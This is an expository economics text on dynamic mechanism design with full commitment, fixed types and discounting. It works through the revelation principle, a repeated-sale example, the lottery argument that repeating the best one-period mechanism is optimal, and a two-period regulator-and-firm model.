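# Dynamic mechanism design with full commitment, discounting and fixed types

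## Private information, commitment and the one-period revelation principle

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not. A seller does not know what a buyer is willing to pay, and a regulator does not know a firm's costs, but each has to choose terms that work reasonably well whatever the truth is. Dynamic mechanism design extends this problem to relationships that last for several periods. With full commitment and fixed types, the rule-writer sets the rules for all periods at the start and cannot change them later, and what the other side privately knows stays the same throughout.

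Mechanism design goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described an economic institution as a communication system. Participants send messages, and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. According to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, the idea found wide application only after 1972, when Hurwicz took into account that participants send whatever message suits them.

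### One seller, one buyer

A seller has a single object that is worth nothing to the seller, and there is one potential buyer. The most the buyer would pay is her value, v. She knows v, but the seller knows only that it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so it exceeds any p in that range with probability 1 − p. In mechanism design, the seller is called the *designer*, the buyer is the *agent*, v is the agent's *type*, and the distribution is the *prior*. An *outcome* consists of the probability q that the buyer gets the object and the average *payment* s that she makes. Her utility is qv − s, and the seller's is s. She can walk away, and this *outside option* is worth zero to her.

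The buyer already knows v when the seller proposes terms, and this timing limits what the seller can earn. Laffont and Martimort (2001) show in *The Theory of Incentives I* that if the contract can be signed before the agent learns her type, and the agent is risk-neutral, private information need not reduce the designer's payoff. In the example, the seller would then charge 1/2, the buyer's expected value before she learns v. The buyer would accept, the sale would always take place, and the seller would collect the whole gain from trade. A buyer who already knows that her value is 0.3 would reject the same offer.

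A *mechanism* is a set of messages that the agent may send, together with a rule that assigns an outcome to each message. A price tag is a mechanism with two messages, "yes" and "no". In a *direct mechanism* the messages are the types themselves: the buyer reports a value r, true or false, gets the object with probability q(r) and pays s(r). Nothing compels her to be honest. The mechanism has *incentive compatibility* if honesty is in her interest anyway, which means that for every true value v and every possible report r

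q(v)v − s(v) ≥ q(r)v − s(r).

The mechanism satisfies the *participation constraint* if q(v)v − s(v) ≥ 0 for every v, so that no type would rather stay out. If the seller always hands over the object and charges the reported value, the mechanism satisfies the participation constraint but violates incentive compatibility, since every buyer would report zero.

With several agents, incentive compatibility usually requires that honesty be best for each agent when she expects the others to be honest. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example in which the seller also has private information. The object is worth 0 or 80 to the seller and 20 or 100 to the buyer, with all four combinations equally likely, and a mediator recommends trade at the midpoint of the reported values whenever the buyer's is higher. A seller with value 0 earns 10 or 50 by being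 honest, for an average of 30. If she claims 80, she loses the sale half the time and gets 90 the other half, for an average of 45. Myerson fixes this by making honesty more profitable and lying less so. When exactly one of the two reports being eager to trade (a value of 0 from the seller or 100 from the buyer), the price becomes 20 instead of 10 if it is the seller and 80 instead of 90 if it is the buyer, and the trade falls through with probability 1/6. Honesty and lying then both earn the eager seller 33.33 on average, which is just enough for incentive compatibility. The fix works only if the two report separately, because a seller who already knew that the buyer had reported 100 would get 50 from honesty and about 67 from lying.

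### The revelation principle

Besides posting a price or using a direct mechanism, a seller could use rounds of haggling, entry fees, sealed offers or coin tosses. The *revelation principle* makes it unnecessary to search through all of these for the best one. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible direct mechanism in which honest reporting produces the same outcome, so the seller need only search among incentive-compatible direct mechanisms.

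For example, suppose the buyer names an offer b between 0 and 1, and the seller has promised to accept it with probability b. A buyer with value v expects a payoff of b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2, so every type offers half her value. Now suppose the buyer instead reports her value, and the seller enters the offer that a buyer with that value would have made, which is half the report. If she reports r, she expects a payoff of (r/2)(v − r/2), which is largest at r = v. She therefore tells the truth, and she gets the object with the same probability and at the same price as before.

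The general proof has the same steps. Let g(m) be the outcome that follows message m in the original mechanism, and let m*(v) be the message that type v sends in equilibrium. The designer builds a direct mechanism in which a report of r leads to the outcome g(m*(r)), which amounts to playing each type's equilibrium strategy for her. An agent of type v who reports r gets the outcome she would have got by sending m*(r) in the original mechanism. She cannot gain from this, because m*(v) was her best available message. She therefore has no reason to misreport, and every type gets the same outcome as before. Each type is also still willing to participate, since her utility is unchanged. With several agents, the designer plays every agent's strategy, and the same argument applies to each agent, holding the others' strategies fixed.

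Allan Gibbard formulated an early version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it later in the decade. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, economists use the principle to find the best direct mechanism and then translate it back into something more familiar, such as a price. They do not offer direct mechanisms as descriptions of real institutions. The Academy also notes that a mechanism may have other equilibria with worse outcomes, which the principle does not rule out. This problem is studied in a separate literature on implementation.

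### The best price and the buyer's rent

If the seller posts a price p, the buyer accepts when v is at least p, which happens with probability 1 − p. Expected revenue is p(1 − p). Its derivative, 1 − 2p, is zero at p = 1/2, and revenue there is 1/4.

Hart and Nisan (2012), in *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items*, credit Roger Myerson's 1981 work with showing that, for a single good, no mechanism earns more than the best take-it-or-leave-it price. This covers schemes such as offering a half chance of the object at a low price alongside a certain sale at a high one. In the uniform case the proof is short. By the revelation principle, only incentive-compatible direct mechanisms matter. Let q(v) be the probability that type v gets the object. Adding the incentive condition for type v imitating type r to the one for r imitating v cancels the payments and leaves (v − r)(q(v) −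 q(r)) ≥ 0, so higher types get the object at least as often as lower ones. The same conditions imply that the buyer's utility rises with her value at the rate q(v). A seller can reproduce all of this with a random price that is at or below v with probability q(v), except for any utility the mechanism leaves to a buyer with value zero, which only lowers revenue. The revenue of any mechanism is therefore at most an average of p(1 − p), the revenue from price p. Since p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4, neither does the average.

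The scheme with half-value offers fits the pattern. It is equivalent to not selling with probability 1/2 and posting a uniformly random price otherwise, and it earns only 1/12.

A seller who knew the buyer's value v would charge v and earn 1/2 on average, twice the 1/4 that the seller earns here. At the price of 1/2, a buyer with value 0.8 keeps 0.3. This is her *information rent*, the utility above the outside option that she keeps because her type is private. The seller cannot take it away while still selling to a buyer with value 0.5 at 0.5, because the buyer with value 0.8 can pretend that her value is 0.5. Averaged over all types, the rent is 1/8. The other 1/8 of the gap between 1/2 and 1/4 is the value lost because buyers with values below 1/2 do not get the object.

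| Price | Seller's revenue | Buyer's average rent | Value lost because no sale takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

A lower price adds some sales, but it also leaves more rent to every buyer who would have bought anyway, so the seller accepts lost sales to limit this rent. Laffont and Martimort put this trade-off between rent and efficiency at the centre of the one-period theory.

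### Discounting and commitment

When the relationship lasts for several periods, some rule has to turn a stream of utilities into one number. The standard rule weights utility in period t by δᵗ⁻¹, where the *discount factor* δ lies between 0 and 1. Yoon (2021), in *Dynamic mechanism design*, writes the agent's total payoff in this form:

u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …

One unit of utility in every period for ever is then worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 units if δ is 0.9.

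*Infinitely Repeated Games* (Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham) explains two ways to interpret δ. The agent may care less about later periods, or she may care about all periods equally but face a probability 1 − δ that the relationship ends after any given one. In the second case, period t takes place with probability δᵗ⁻¹, so expected utility is the same sum. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) considers a random end often more realistic than a fixed number of rounds, since buyer and seller may not know how many times they will deal with each other. The parties can differ in patience, but the chance of ending is the same for both if they agree on the odds. *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2017) assumes a common discount factor so that nobody can profit merely from differences in patience.

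*Full commitment* means that the designer binds itself at the start to rules for all periods, whatever it later learns. Laffont and Martimort describe it as a court that enforces the contract perfectly, with no renegotiating and no reneging. Suppose the seller in the example runs the price of 1/2 as a direct mechanism. If the buyer reports 0.3, the object stays unsold, and both would gain by renegotiating and trading at 0.2. If she reports 0.8, the seller would like to renege and charge 0.8. A buyer who expects either will not report honestly, and the proof of the revelation principle fails because it relied on the designer to play the buyer's strategy faithfully on her behalf. In a single period, the seller can avoid this problem by letting the buyer choose from a menu, since nothing remains to renegotiate once she has chosen and paid. If there is a next period, however, the seller can then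 use whatever her choice revealed.

In practice, a party to a contract that courts enforce comes closest to full commitment, though a court will not usually stop two parties who both want to change their terms. Devanur and colleagues interpret the annual and two-year contracts of telephone and internet providers as promises not to raise prices. Promises not to lower them are rare and harder to enforce, since a price cut that leads to a sale benefits both sides. A regulator may get something similar from a statute that fixes a pricing formula for years ahead, until a later legislature amends it. An auction house that publishes its rules is bound to the extent that breaking them would drive customers away. Full commitment is a useful assumption even though all of these fall short of it, because a designer who can commit could always commit to whatever it would have done without that power.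 The result is therefore an upper limit on what designers with less power to commit can achieve.

Bergemann and Välimäki treat types that change over time as the distinguishing feature of dynamic mechanism design. Their typical buyer signs a gym or telephone contract without knowing how much she will value the service next year. A buyer with a fixed type already knows this when she signs, so she could reveal all her private information to the seller in a single honest report.

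Selling the same item today and tomorrow amounts to selling two goods, and selling two goods can be more than twice as profitable as selling one. In an example from Hart and Nisan, a buyer's value for each of two goods is 1 or 2 with equal chances, independently. Sold separately, each good earns 1. A bundle of both at a price of 3 sells with probability 3/4 and earns 2.25. But when one item is sold twice to a buyer whose type is fixed, her value is the same for both goods. Leaving discounting aside, the bundle is then worth either 2 or 4 to her, and no bundle price earns more than the 2 from selling separately. The seller could also commit on the first day to other schemes, such as prices that start low and rise, prices that depend on what she bought before, or making her wait. It is not obvious whether any scheme can earn more than posting the price of 1/2 in every period, which earns 1/4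 per period, when the buyer's type is drawn only once.

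## One report for many periods: the general model and a repeated sale

If the buyer's value never changes and the seller can commit, no long-term plan earns more than posting a price of 1/2 in every period, even if the plan includes rising prices, loyalty discounts or waiting times. The proof converts the long-term plan into a one-period mechanism, for which the best price is already known. Most of the proof doesn't depend on the selling setting, but it requires a direct mechanism that covers many periods.

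### The dynamic direct mechanism

The seller now has one new unit each period, and a unit not sold in its period becomes worthless. Devanur and colleagues give the example of a customer who likes to eat one fresh fish a day.

In a *dynamic direct mechanism*, the buyer makes a single report r before the first period, and this report determines what happens in all of them. In period t she gets the unit with probability qₜ(r) and pays sₜ(r) on average. If her true value is v, her cumulative discounted utility from reporting r is

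U(r, v) = [q₁(r)v − s₁(r)] + δ[q₂(r)v − s₂(r)] + δ²[q₃(r)v − s₃(r)] + …

Incentive compatibility now requires that U(v, v) ≥ U(r, v) for every true value v and every report r. If the buyer decides only once whether to sign, the participation constraint is U(v, v) ≥ 0.

To compare two reports, the buyer needs only two numbers for each: the discounted total of units, Q(r) = q₁(r) + δq₂(r) + …, and the discounted total of payments, S(r) = s₁(r) + δs₂(r) + …. Her utility is Q(r)v − S(r), the same form as in the one-period sale. Laffont and Martimort similarly simplify their two-period contract by replacing the two payments with one discounted total, since a risk-neutral agent does not care how the total is spread across the periods.

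In a real long-term contract, this month's price would more likely depend on what the buyer did last month. Laffont and Martimort allow for this with two payment rules, the second of which depends on the quantities traded in both periods. The revelation principle still reduces such a contract to a single report. Because the buyer knows her value v and the seller has announced all the rules before the first period, she can work out then what she would do in every later period after every possible history. Her plan depends only on v, so the seller can ask her for v and carry out the plan for her.

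The seller could ask the buyer for her value again in each period, but would gain nothing by doing so. An honest buyer repeats her first answer, so her later answers add no information. A dishonest buyer, however, can now vary her answers. With two possible values and ten periods, there are 1,024 sequences of answers, and honesty must be at least as good for her as each of the other 1,023. With a single question, there is only one lie to rule out. Suppose honesty is best when the seller asks ten times. The seller can then drop the last nine questions and act as if the buyer had given her first answer every time. An honest buyer gets exactly what she got before, and any remaining lie is equivalent to telling the same lie ten times, which already left her no better off than honesty.

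Later reports are useful when the type changes. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025) repeats an example from Ball and Kattwinkel in which an agent's value is low or high with equal chances, and the designer wants to give her a good for free only when her value is high. This fails in a single period because she would always report a high value. But if her value is redrawn at random every period, an honest agent reports a high value about half the time, and the designer can penalise an agent who does so much more often. Because this limits how often she can report a high value, she does best to do so when her value is high. The check is useless with a fixed type, because an agent who reports a high value every time may be honest. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* is about what agents learn from trying out a mechanism repeatedly, and it assumes redrawn types partly for this reason. With a persistent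 type, a designer who can use any dynamic mechanism asks the agent for her type only once, so she has no chance to experiment.

### Honest overall, but not in every period

Suppose there are two periods, δ is 1/2, and the buyer's value is either 1 or 3. The seller offers both units together for 4, payable in period 1. A buyer with value 3 gets 3 now and 3 later, worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, so she accepts and nets 0.5. A buyer with value 1 declines because the two units are worth only 1.5 to her. In the equivalent direct mechanism, a buyer who reports 3 gets both units and pays 4, a buyer who reports 1 gets nothing and pays nothing, and neither type gains by lying.

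The seller could collect the same discounted total in other ways. Two payments of 8/3 are worth 8/3 + 4/3 = 4 at the start, and a single payment of 8 in period 2 is also worth 4.

| How a buyer with value 3 pays | Her utility in period 1 | Her utility in period 2 | Cumulative discounted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in period 1 | −1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 8/3 in each period | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 8 in period 2 | 3 | −5 | 0.5 |

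A stricter kind of incentive compatibility would require honesty to be best in each period taken by itself:

qₜ(v)v − sₜ(v) ≥ qₜ(r)v − sₜ(r) for every t.

Multiplying each of these inequalities by δᵗ⁻¹ and adding them up gives the cumulative condition, so the strict kind implies the cumulative kind. The reverse is false, as the payment of 4 up front shows. In period 1, a buyer with value 3 would rather report 1 and get 0 instead of −1. In period 2, a buyer with value 1 would rather report 3, since the second unit then comes free. If the seller took a new report in each period and acted only on that report, a buyer with value 3 would report 1 and then 3. She would net 1.5 and the seller would earn nothing. With a single report, she gets the free second unit only if she also pays for the first.

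In this example the seller can fix the problem by charging 8/3 in each period, which satisfies both conditions. But the cumulative condition also allows patterns of trade that no payments could support period by period. Suppose a buyer who reports 3 gets only the first unit, for a price of 2, and a buyer who reports 1 gets only the second unit, for a price of 1 in period 2. A buyer with value 3 nets 1 if she is honest. If she lies, she gets a utility of 2 in period 2, which is also worth 1 at the start. A buyer with value 1 nets 0 from honesty and −1 from lying. So the mechanism satisfies cumulative incentive compatibility, even though the unit in period 2 goes to the buyer who values it less. This could not happen in a one-period mechanism, where higher types get the object at least as often as lower ones. The designer of a long-term mechanism therefore has more freedom than the designer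 of a one-period mechanism, and one might expect the seller to benefit from it.

### When the buyer can leave

The timing of payments matters more if the buyer can leave midway. When the payment of 8 is due in period 2, a buyer with value 3 has already enjoyed the first unit and would lose 5 by staying, so she leaves if she can. A buyer with value 1 would claim a value of 3, take the first unit for free, and leave too. In both cases the seller gives away one unit and collects no money.

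To keep a buyer who can quit, the mechanism has to offer her a payoff of at least zero from each period onwards, counting only what is still to come. The payment of 4 up front passes this test because the free unit she gets later makes up for her loss of 1 in period 1. It fails a still stricter test, which requires that she not lose in any single period and suits a buyer who has no savings and cannot borrow. Two payments of 8/3 pass all of these tests.

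Laffont and Martimort first assume that the agent commits to stay once she has signed, so a gain in one period can cover a loss in the other. This leaves the timing of the agent's rent undetermined, because many payment schedules have the same discounted total. Laffont and Martimort then consider an agent who signs before learning her type and cannot bear a loss in any period. The quantities traded are the same, but the timing of the rent is now determined. This agent never has a reason to quit, so the designer does not need her promise to stay.

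### The averaging argument

The designer gains nothing from the extra freedom. To see this in general, let x be everything that happens in one period, including any payment. Type v gets utility u(x, v) from x, and the designer gets w(x, v). A dynamic direct mechanism assigns an outcome xₜ(r) to each report r and each period t. Let D be the sum of the discount weights, 1 + δ + δ² + …, which is 1/(1 − δ) if the relationship never ends and 1 + δ if it lasts two periods.

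The designer can turn any long-term mechanism that satisfies cumulative incentive compatibility and the participation constraint at the start into a one-period mechanism. After the agent reports r, the designer draws a period t with probability δᵗ⁻¹/D and carries out xₜ(r), the outcome that the long-term mechanism would have produced in that period. With δ = 0.9 and no last period, the designer draws period 1 with probability 0.1, period 2 with probability 0.09, period 3 with probability 0.081, and so on.

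An agent of type v who reports r in this one-period mechanism has expected utility

[u(x₁(r), v) + δu(x₂(r), v) + δ²u(x₃(r), v) + …]/D = U(r, v)/D.

This is her cumulative discounted utility from the same report in the long-term mechanism, divided by D. Dividing every report's utility by the same positive number does not change which report is best, so reporting truthfully is still optimal. An agent who was willing to sign the long-term contract is also willing to take part in the lottery if staying out gives her zero utility in both cases.

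The designer's expected payoff from the lottery is also its long-term payoff divided by D. The lottery is a one-period mechanism, so it can't earn more than the static optimum, which is the best one-period mechanism when lotteries are allowed. If the static optimum earns w*, the long-term mechanism therefore earns at most D times w*. The designer can earn exactly that by repeating the static optimum in every period, which completes the proof. The designer never has to run the lottery, which is used only to compare the two payoffs.

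In the mechanism that gave the second unit to the low-value buyer, D is 1.5, so the lottery picks period 1 with probability 2/3 and period 2 with probability 1/3. A buyer who reports 3 gets the object with probability 2/3 and pays 4/3 on average. A buyer who reports 1 gets it with probability 1/3 and pays 1/3 on average. The higher type therefore gets the object more often on average, even though only the lower type gets it in period 2. If the two values are equally likely, the lottery earns 5/6, while a one-period price of 3 earns 3/2. Over both periods, the original mechanism earns 1.25, the repeated price of 3 earns 2.25, and the bundle at 4 earns 2.

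The proof also holds if the long-term mechanism is random. Suppose the seller tosses a coin at the start, then delivers in odd periods if it lands heads and in even periods if it lands tails. The outcomes of different periods are correlated, but the buyer adds up her utility across periods, so she cares only about her chance of receiving a unit in each period.

Repeating the static optimum also works when the buyer is free to leave, because every type gets at least zero in each period, which meets even the strictest participation test. The upper limit on the designer's payoff holds when the buyer has to stay, so giving her the right to leave does not lower that payoff in this setting. More serious breaches can lower it. In *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement*, Martimort, Semenov and Stole study a buyer who does not know a seller's cost, which stays the same over time, when either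 side can break the contract and pay a penalty. The best contract would be the same in every period if the buyer knew the cost, but the terms may have to change over time when the cost is private.

### From the lottery to a constant contract

Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, use a two-period version of this argument for a regulator and a firm. Their lottery picks the first period's terms with probability 1/(1 + δ) and the second period's with probability δ/(1 + δ). They then add a step, replacing the lottery with its average terms in both periods. They do this because the parties' payoffs are concave, so each party likes the average of two outcomes at least as much as a gamble between them.

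In the sale, utility is linear in the probability of getting the unit and in the average payment, so averaging leaves utility unchanged for every type and every report. Every long-term mechanism therefore has a constant counterpart with the same utilities and revenue. For example, a payment of 4 up front becomes a payment of 8/3 in each period.

Where payoffs are curved, concavity alone is not quite enough, because averaging makes a contract more attractive both to the type it is meant for and to other types who might falsely claim it. Suppose a contract requires a firm to bring its cost down to 2 in one period and to 4 in the other, with equal weight on both. A firm whose cost would otherwise be 6 has to cut it by 4 and then by 2. If its disutility is half the square of the cut, that disutility is 8 and then 2, or 5 on average. A steady target of 3 lowers the average to 4.5, so the regulator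 can reduce the payment by 0.5.

A more efficient firm, with a cost of 5, might take this contract by pretending to have a cost of 6. It also saves 0.5 from the steady target, since its disutility falls from 2.5 to 2. The lower payment cancels this saving too, so lying is no more attractive than before. But the two savings are equal only because the disutility is quadratic. With some other functions, the dishonest firm would save more than the honest one, and averaging could then violate incentive compatibility. The lottery argument avoids this problem because it never replaces the lottery, which is why the static optimum has to allow for lotteries. Laffont and Tirole (1988) keep the result in the published version but leave out the proof.

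Devanur and colleagues prove a more general version that allows any number of agents and any set of outcomes, with or without money. The designer's goal may be revenue, a fair division or an early finish to a set of jobs. The discount weights do not have to shrink at a constant rate, but the proof does require them to have a finite sum. The weight on period t is the probability that the relationship lasts that long times the weight the parties place on that period. Laffont and Martimort let δ be greater than 1 in their two-period model, to cover cases where the second period is much longer than the first.

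Devanur and colleagues apply the same lottery to a designer who cannot commit and chooses its terms as it goes along. The one-period designer collects the agents' types, draws a day, simulates the equilibrium up to that day on their behalf, and applies that day's outcome. A designer without commitment therefore also can't do better than repeating the static optimum.

### The repeated sale

With a value distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the static optimum is a price of 1/2, which earns 1/4. The best long-term mechanism therefore posts 1/2 in every period and earns (1/4)/(1 − δ) in total, or 2.5 if δ is 0.9. The buyer's average rent is half of that, 1.25. Devanur and colleagues write the discount factor as 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the relationship ends after any given day, so they write the same total as 1/(4δ). Over n days without discounting, the total is n/4.

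The seller could instead charge 5 in the first period for a unit in every period from then on. If δ is 0.9, that stream is worth 10v to the buyer, and she accepts if v is at least 1/2. The seller again collects 5 with probability 1/2, so this subscription earns as much as a price per unit. However, a buyer without savings could afford only the price per unit.

The seller could try to improve on this by basing later prices on the buyer's earlier choices, most obviously by lowering the price after a refusal. Devanur and colleagues consider two days without discounting. The price is 1/2 on the first day, stays there if the buyer accepts, and drops to 1/4 if she refuses. They use this plan to show what goes wrong when the seller cannot commit, but a seller with full commitment could also adopt it.

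The plan lowers revenue from 0.5 to 0.375 because some buyers who would have bought on both days wait for the discount instead. A buyer with value v gets 2v − 1 from buying on both days and v − 1/4 from waiting, so she prefers to wait if v is below 3/4. Buyers with values between 1/4 and 1/2, who would otherwise have paid nothing, now pay 1/4. Buyers with values between 1/2 and 3/4 also pay 1/4, but they would otherwise have paid 1 over the two days. Each group has probability 1/4, so the seller gains 1/16 from the first and loses 3/16 from the second. If buyers ignored the future, the second group would still buy on both days and the plan would raise revenue.

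The averaging argument gives the same answer. Picking one of the two days at random turns the plan into a one-period menu, in which the buyer can get the object for certain at 1/2 or a half chance of it for an average payment of 1/8. A coin toss between a price of 1/4 and a price of 3/4 would give every buyer the same chance of getting the object and the same average payment. Either of those prices earns 3/16, so the plan earns twice that, or 0.375, over the two days. The seller has in effect replaced the best price with a gamble between one that is too low and one that is too high.

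The discount hurts the seller more when δ is higher. Suppose the relationship never ends, δ is 0.9, and a single refusal lowers the price from 1/2 to 1/4 for good. Buying at once and continuing at 1/2 gives the buyer 10(v − 1/2), while waiting one period gives 9(v − 1/4). Waiting is better for every v up to 1, so nobody buys in the first period. The seller then sells at 1/4 from the second period on and earns 9 × 3/16, or about 1.69, instead of the 2.5 from keeping the price at 1/2.

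Charging repeat buyers more does not help the seller either. Suppose there are two days without discounting and the price starts at 1/2. On the second day, it rises to 3/4 for a buyer who accepted on the first and stays at 1/2 for one who refused. Buyers with values of at least 3/4 buy twice and pay 1.25 in total. Those with values between 1/2 and 3/4 buy once, for 1/2. The seller earns 0.4375, the same as it would by posting 1/2 on one day and 3/4 on the other.

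Online shops can keep the records that such plans require. Acquisti and Varian (2001), in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History*, study a monopoly merchant whose customers' values stay constant. They use earlier results to show that a merchant who can commit to a pricing policy could set prices that separate high-value from low-value customers, but would never find it profitable.

### "False dynamics"

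Laffont and Martimort credit Kevin Roberts (1983) and David Baron and David Besanko (1984) with first establishing the result, in different settings. Baron and Besanko's *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship* models a regulator who commits to a policy for the whole period of regulation, while the firm privately observes costs that may change over time. The optimal pricing policy depends on how much the firm's information in one period reveals about later periods. In the extreme case, costs never change, so the first period reveals everything about the rest. The best contract still ignores the past and repeats the one-period terms.

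According to Laffont and Martimort, economists sometimes call models of this kind "false dynamics". The parties trade on many dates, but the agent learns nothing new after the first, and the designer has committed not to react to what it learns. The contract therefore amounts to a one-period contract for several goods delivered on different dates. The label also covers a case of hidden effort in which the agent works only once, at the start, and the work yields uncertain returns over several periods. The best contract is again like a one-period contract, with the discounted sum of the profits as the return.

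However, the designer does learn a good deal, for instance that a buyer who refuses the price of 1/2 has a value below 1/2. According to Laffont and Tirole, the designer does best to commit not to use such information, because the agent would anticipate its use and change her behaviour in the first period, as the waiting buyers did in the discount plan.

### What the argument needs

The proof uses the assumption of fixed types when it evaluates the outcomes of all periods with the same v. Suppose instead that the buyer's value for the second unit is a new random draw, which she does not know when she signs. The seller can then charge every buyer δ/2 in advance for the second unit, which is its expected discounted value to her. Together with the price of 1/2 for the first unit, this earns 1/4 + δ/2, more than the (1 + δ)/4 from repeating the static optimum. More generally, Laffont and Tirole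 explain that with independent draws all the inefficiency falls in the first period, since the agent has no real informational advantage about later periods when she signs.

Utility must also be additive over periods. If a customer who ate fish yesterday values fish half as much today, her value for today's outcome depends on yesterday's, and a lottery that picks a single day does not correctly represent her utility. The agent must also judge outcomes the same way in each period. In Hart and Nisan's example of two different goods, the buyer's type is a pair of values that never changes, yet the seller earns more from the bundle than from selling the goods separately. The averaging argument does not apply because the seller faces a different one-period problem for each good.

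The feasible outcomes must also be the same in every period. Any outcome the designer chooses in period t must be feasible in the one-period problem, and the static optimum must be feasible in every period. This holds for a seller who has fresh fish each period, but not for a seller with a single durable object, who has nothing left to offer after selling it.

The designer and the agent need a common discount factor because the lottery has only one set of probabilities. In the example with values 1 and 3, a buyer with a discount factor of 1/2 is indifferent between paying 4 now and 8 next period. To a seller with a discount factor of 0.9, the later payment is worth 7.2. If the buyer cannot leave, the seller can earn more than the repeated static optimum just by lending to her.

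Lotteries must count as one-period mechanisms because a long-term mechanism can reproduce their effect without randomizing. If δ is 1/2 and the relationship never ends, periods 2, 4, 6 and so on carry 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 of the total discount weight. A buyer who gets a unit in each of those periods is as well off as one who has a one-third chance of a unit in every period. A designer who could not use lotteries in a single period might do better over many periods by alternating between outcomes. In the sale this makes no difference, because no one-period lottery earns more than the best price.

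## Regulating a firm whose costs never change

In the repeated sale, the best one-period mechanism was a single price. A regulator who buys from a firm with unknown costs usually does better with a menu, in which a low-cost firm produces a lot at a low price per unit and a high-cost firm produces less at a higher price. If costs never change, the averaging argument implies that the regulator should offer the best one-period menu in every period. Solving the two-period problem directly shows where this result comes from, when the firm receives its rent, and what a regulator loses if it cannot commit.

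### The regulator's problem

Laffont and Martimort study a firm that produces for two periods. An output of q is worth S(q) to the regulator, and each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Each unit costs a type L (low-cost) firm c to produce and a type H (high-cost) firm c + d. The firm knows its type before the regulator offers a contract, but the regulator knows only that the type is L with probability ν. The regulator maximises the value of the output minus its payments to the firm, the firm maximises those payments minus its costs, and both discount the second period by δ.

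As an example, let S(q) = 10q − q²/2, so an additional unit is worth 10 − q. The unit cost is 2 or 4 with equal probability, and δ is 1/2.

A regulator who knew the firm's cost would raise output until one more unit was worth exactly what it cost to produce. Each period, it would buy 8 units from type L for 16 or 6 units from type H for 24, just covering the firm's costs. That leaves the regulator with 32 per period from type L and 18 from type H. The average is 25 per period, or 37.5 over both periods.

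If a regulator who doesn't know the firm's cost offered both contracts and let the firm choose, a type L firm would pick the one meant for type H. In each period it would collect 24 for 6 units that cost it 12, keeping a profit of 12. A type H firm would not pick the contract meant for type L, because it would receive 16 for 8 units that cost it 32.

The firm reports L or H once, and its report r determines the outputs q₁(r) and q₂(r). As in the repeated sale, the agent's total payoff depends on only two discounted sums, here T(r) for payments and Q(r) = q₁(r) + δq₂(r) for output. An honest firm's profit over the whole relationship is then

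U(L) = T(L) − cQ(L) for type L, and

U(H) = T(H) − (c + d)Q(H) for type H.

### Two of the four constraints matter

A type L firm that reports H receives T(H) and produces Q(H), but it saves d on every unit compared with a real type H firm. Its profit is therefore U(H) + dQ(H). A type H firm that reports L has an extra cost of d on every unit and makes U(L) − dQ(L). With the two participation constraints, this gives four conditions:

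- Type L does not gain by reporting H: U(L) ≥ U(H) + dQ(H).
- Type H does not gain by reporting L: U(H) ≥ U(L) − dQ(L).
- Type L is willing to sign: U(L) ≥ 0.
- Type H is willing to sign: U(H) ≥ 0.

All four apply to discounted sums, and for the moment the firm has promised to stay once it signs.

If type H at least breaks even and type L has no reason to lie, type L makes a profit of at least dQ(H). It is therefore willing to sign, and its participation constraint is redundant. Laffont and Martimort also at first ignore the condition that type H must not report L, because only type L would gain by lying under the full-information contracts. They later check that their solution satisfies this condition.

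The two remaining conditions must hold with equality. If U(H) were above zero, the regulator could lower both types' payments by the same small amount without changing either type's preferred report. If type L strictly preferred to be honest, the regulator could lower type L's payment alone. So type H makes no profit, and type L's information rent is

U(L) = dQ(H) = d[q₁(H) + δq₂(H)].

This rent depends on type H's output and not on type L's, so the regulator can reduce it only by buying less from the high-cost firm.

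### The same reduced output in both periods

Substituting these profits into the regulator's payoff gives the expected value of output minus its cost, less the expected rent νdQ(H). Type L's output does not affect the rent, so the regulator sets it at the efficient level in each period, where the value of an additional unit, S′(q), equals c.

An additional unit from type H in period 1 brings a net gain of S′(q) − (c + d) with probability 1 − ν. It also raises type L's rent by d, which the regulator pays with probability ν. At the best output the two effects cancel:

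(1 − ν)[S′(q) − (c + d)] = νd, or S′(q) = c + d + [ν/(1 − ν)]d.

In period 2 the net gain and the additional rent are both worth δ times as much, so δ cancels and the condition is the same as in period 1. The optimal two-period contract therefore repeats the optimal one-period contract, which is Laffont and Martimort's Proposition 8.1. Type L produces efficiently in both periods, and type H produces the same inefficiently small amount in both. The omitted condition also holds. A type H firm that reported L would make d[Q(H) − Q(L)], which is negative because type L produces more than type H.

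In the example, type L produces 8 units per period and type H produces 4, the output at which an additional unit is worth 4 + 2 = 6. The table gives the regulator's payoff per period for several outputs of type H, with type L's output fixed at 8.

| Type H's output | Value minus cost when the firm is type H | Type L's rent per period | Regulator's expected payoff per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 12 | 19 |
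| 5 | 17.5 | 10 | 19.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 6 | 19.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Reducing output from 6 units to 5 loses little surplus, because the sixth unit is worth barely more than it costs, and cuts the rent by 2. Reducing output from 4 units to 3 also cuts the rent by 2 but loses 2.5 of surplus.

Over both periods, type L's rent is 8 + 4 = 12 and the regulator's payoff is 20 + 10 = 30. The regulator can carry out the contract by letting the firm choose between delivering 8 units per period for 24 and delivering 4 units per period for 16, with the choice binding for both periods. The low-cost firm gets 3 per unit and the high-cost firm gets 4. A type L firm makes 8 per period from either option, which is just enough to keep it from posing as a high-cost firm.

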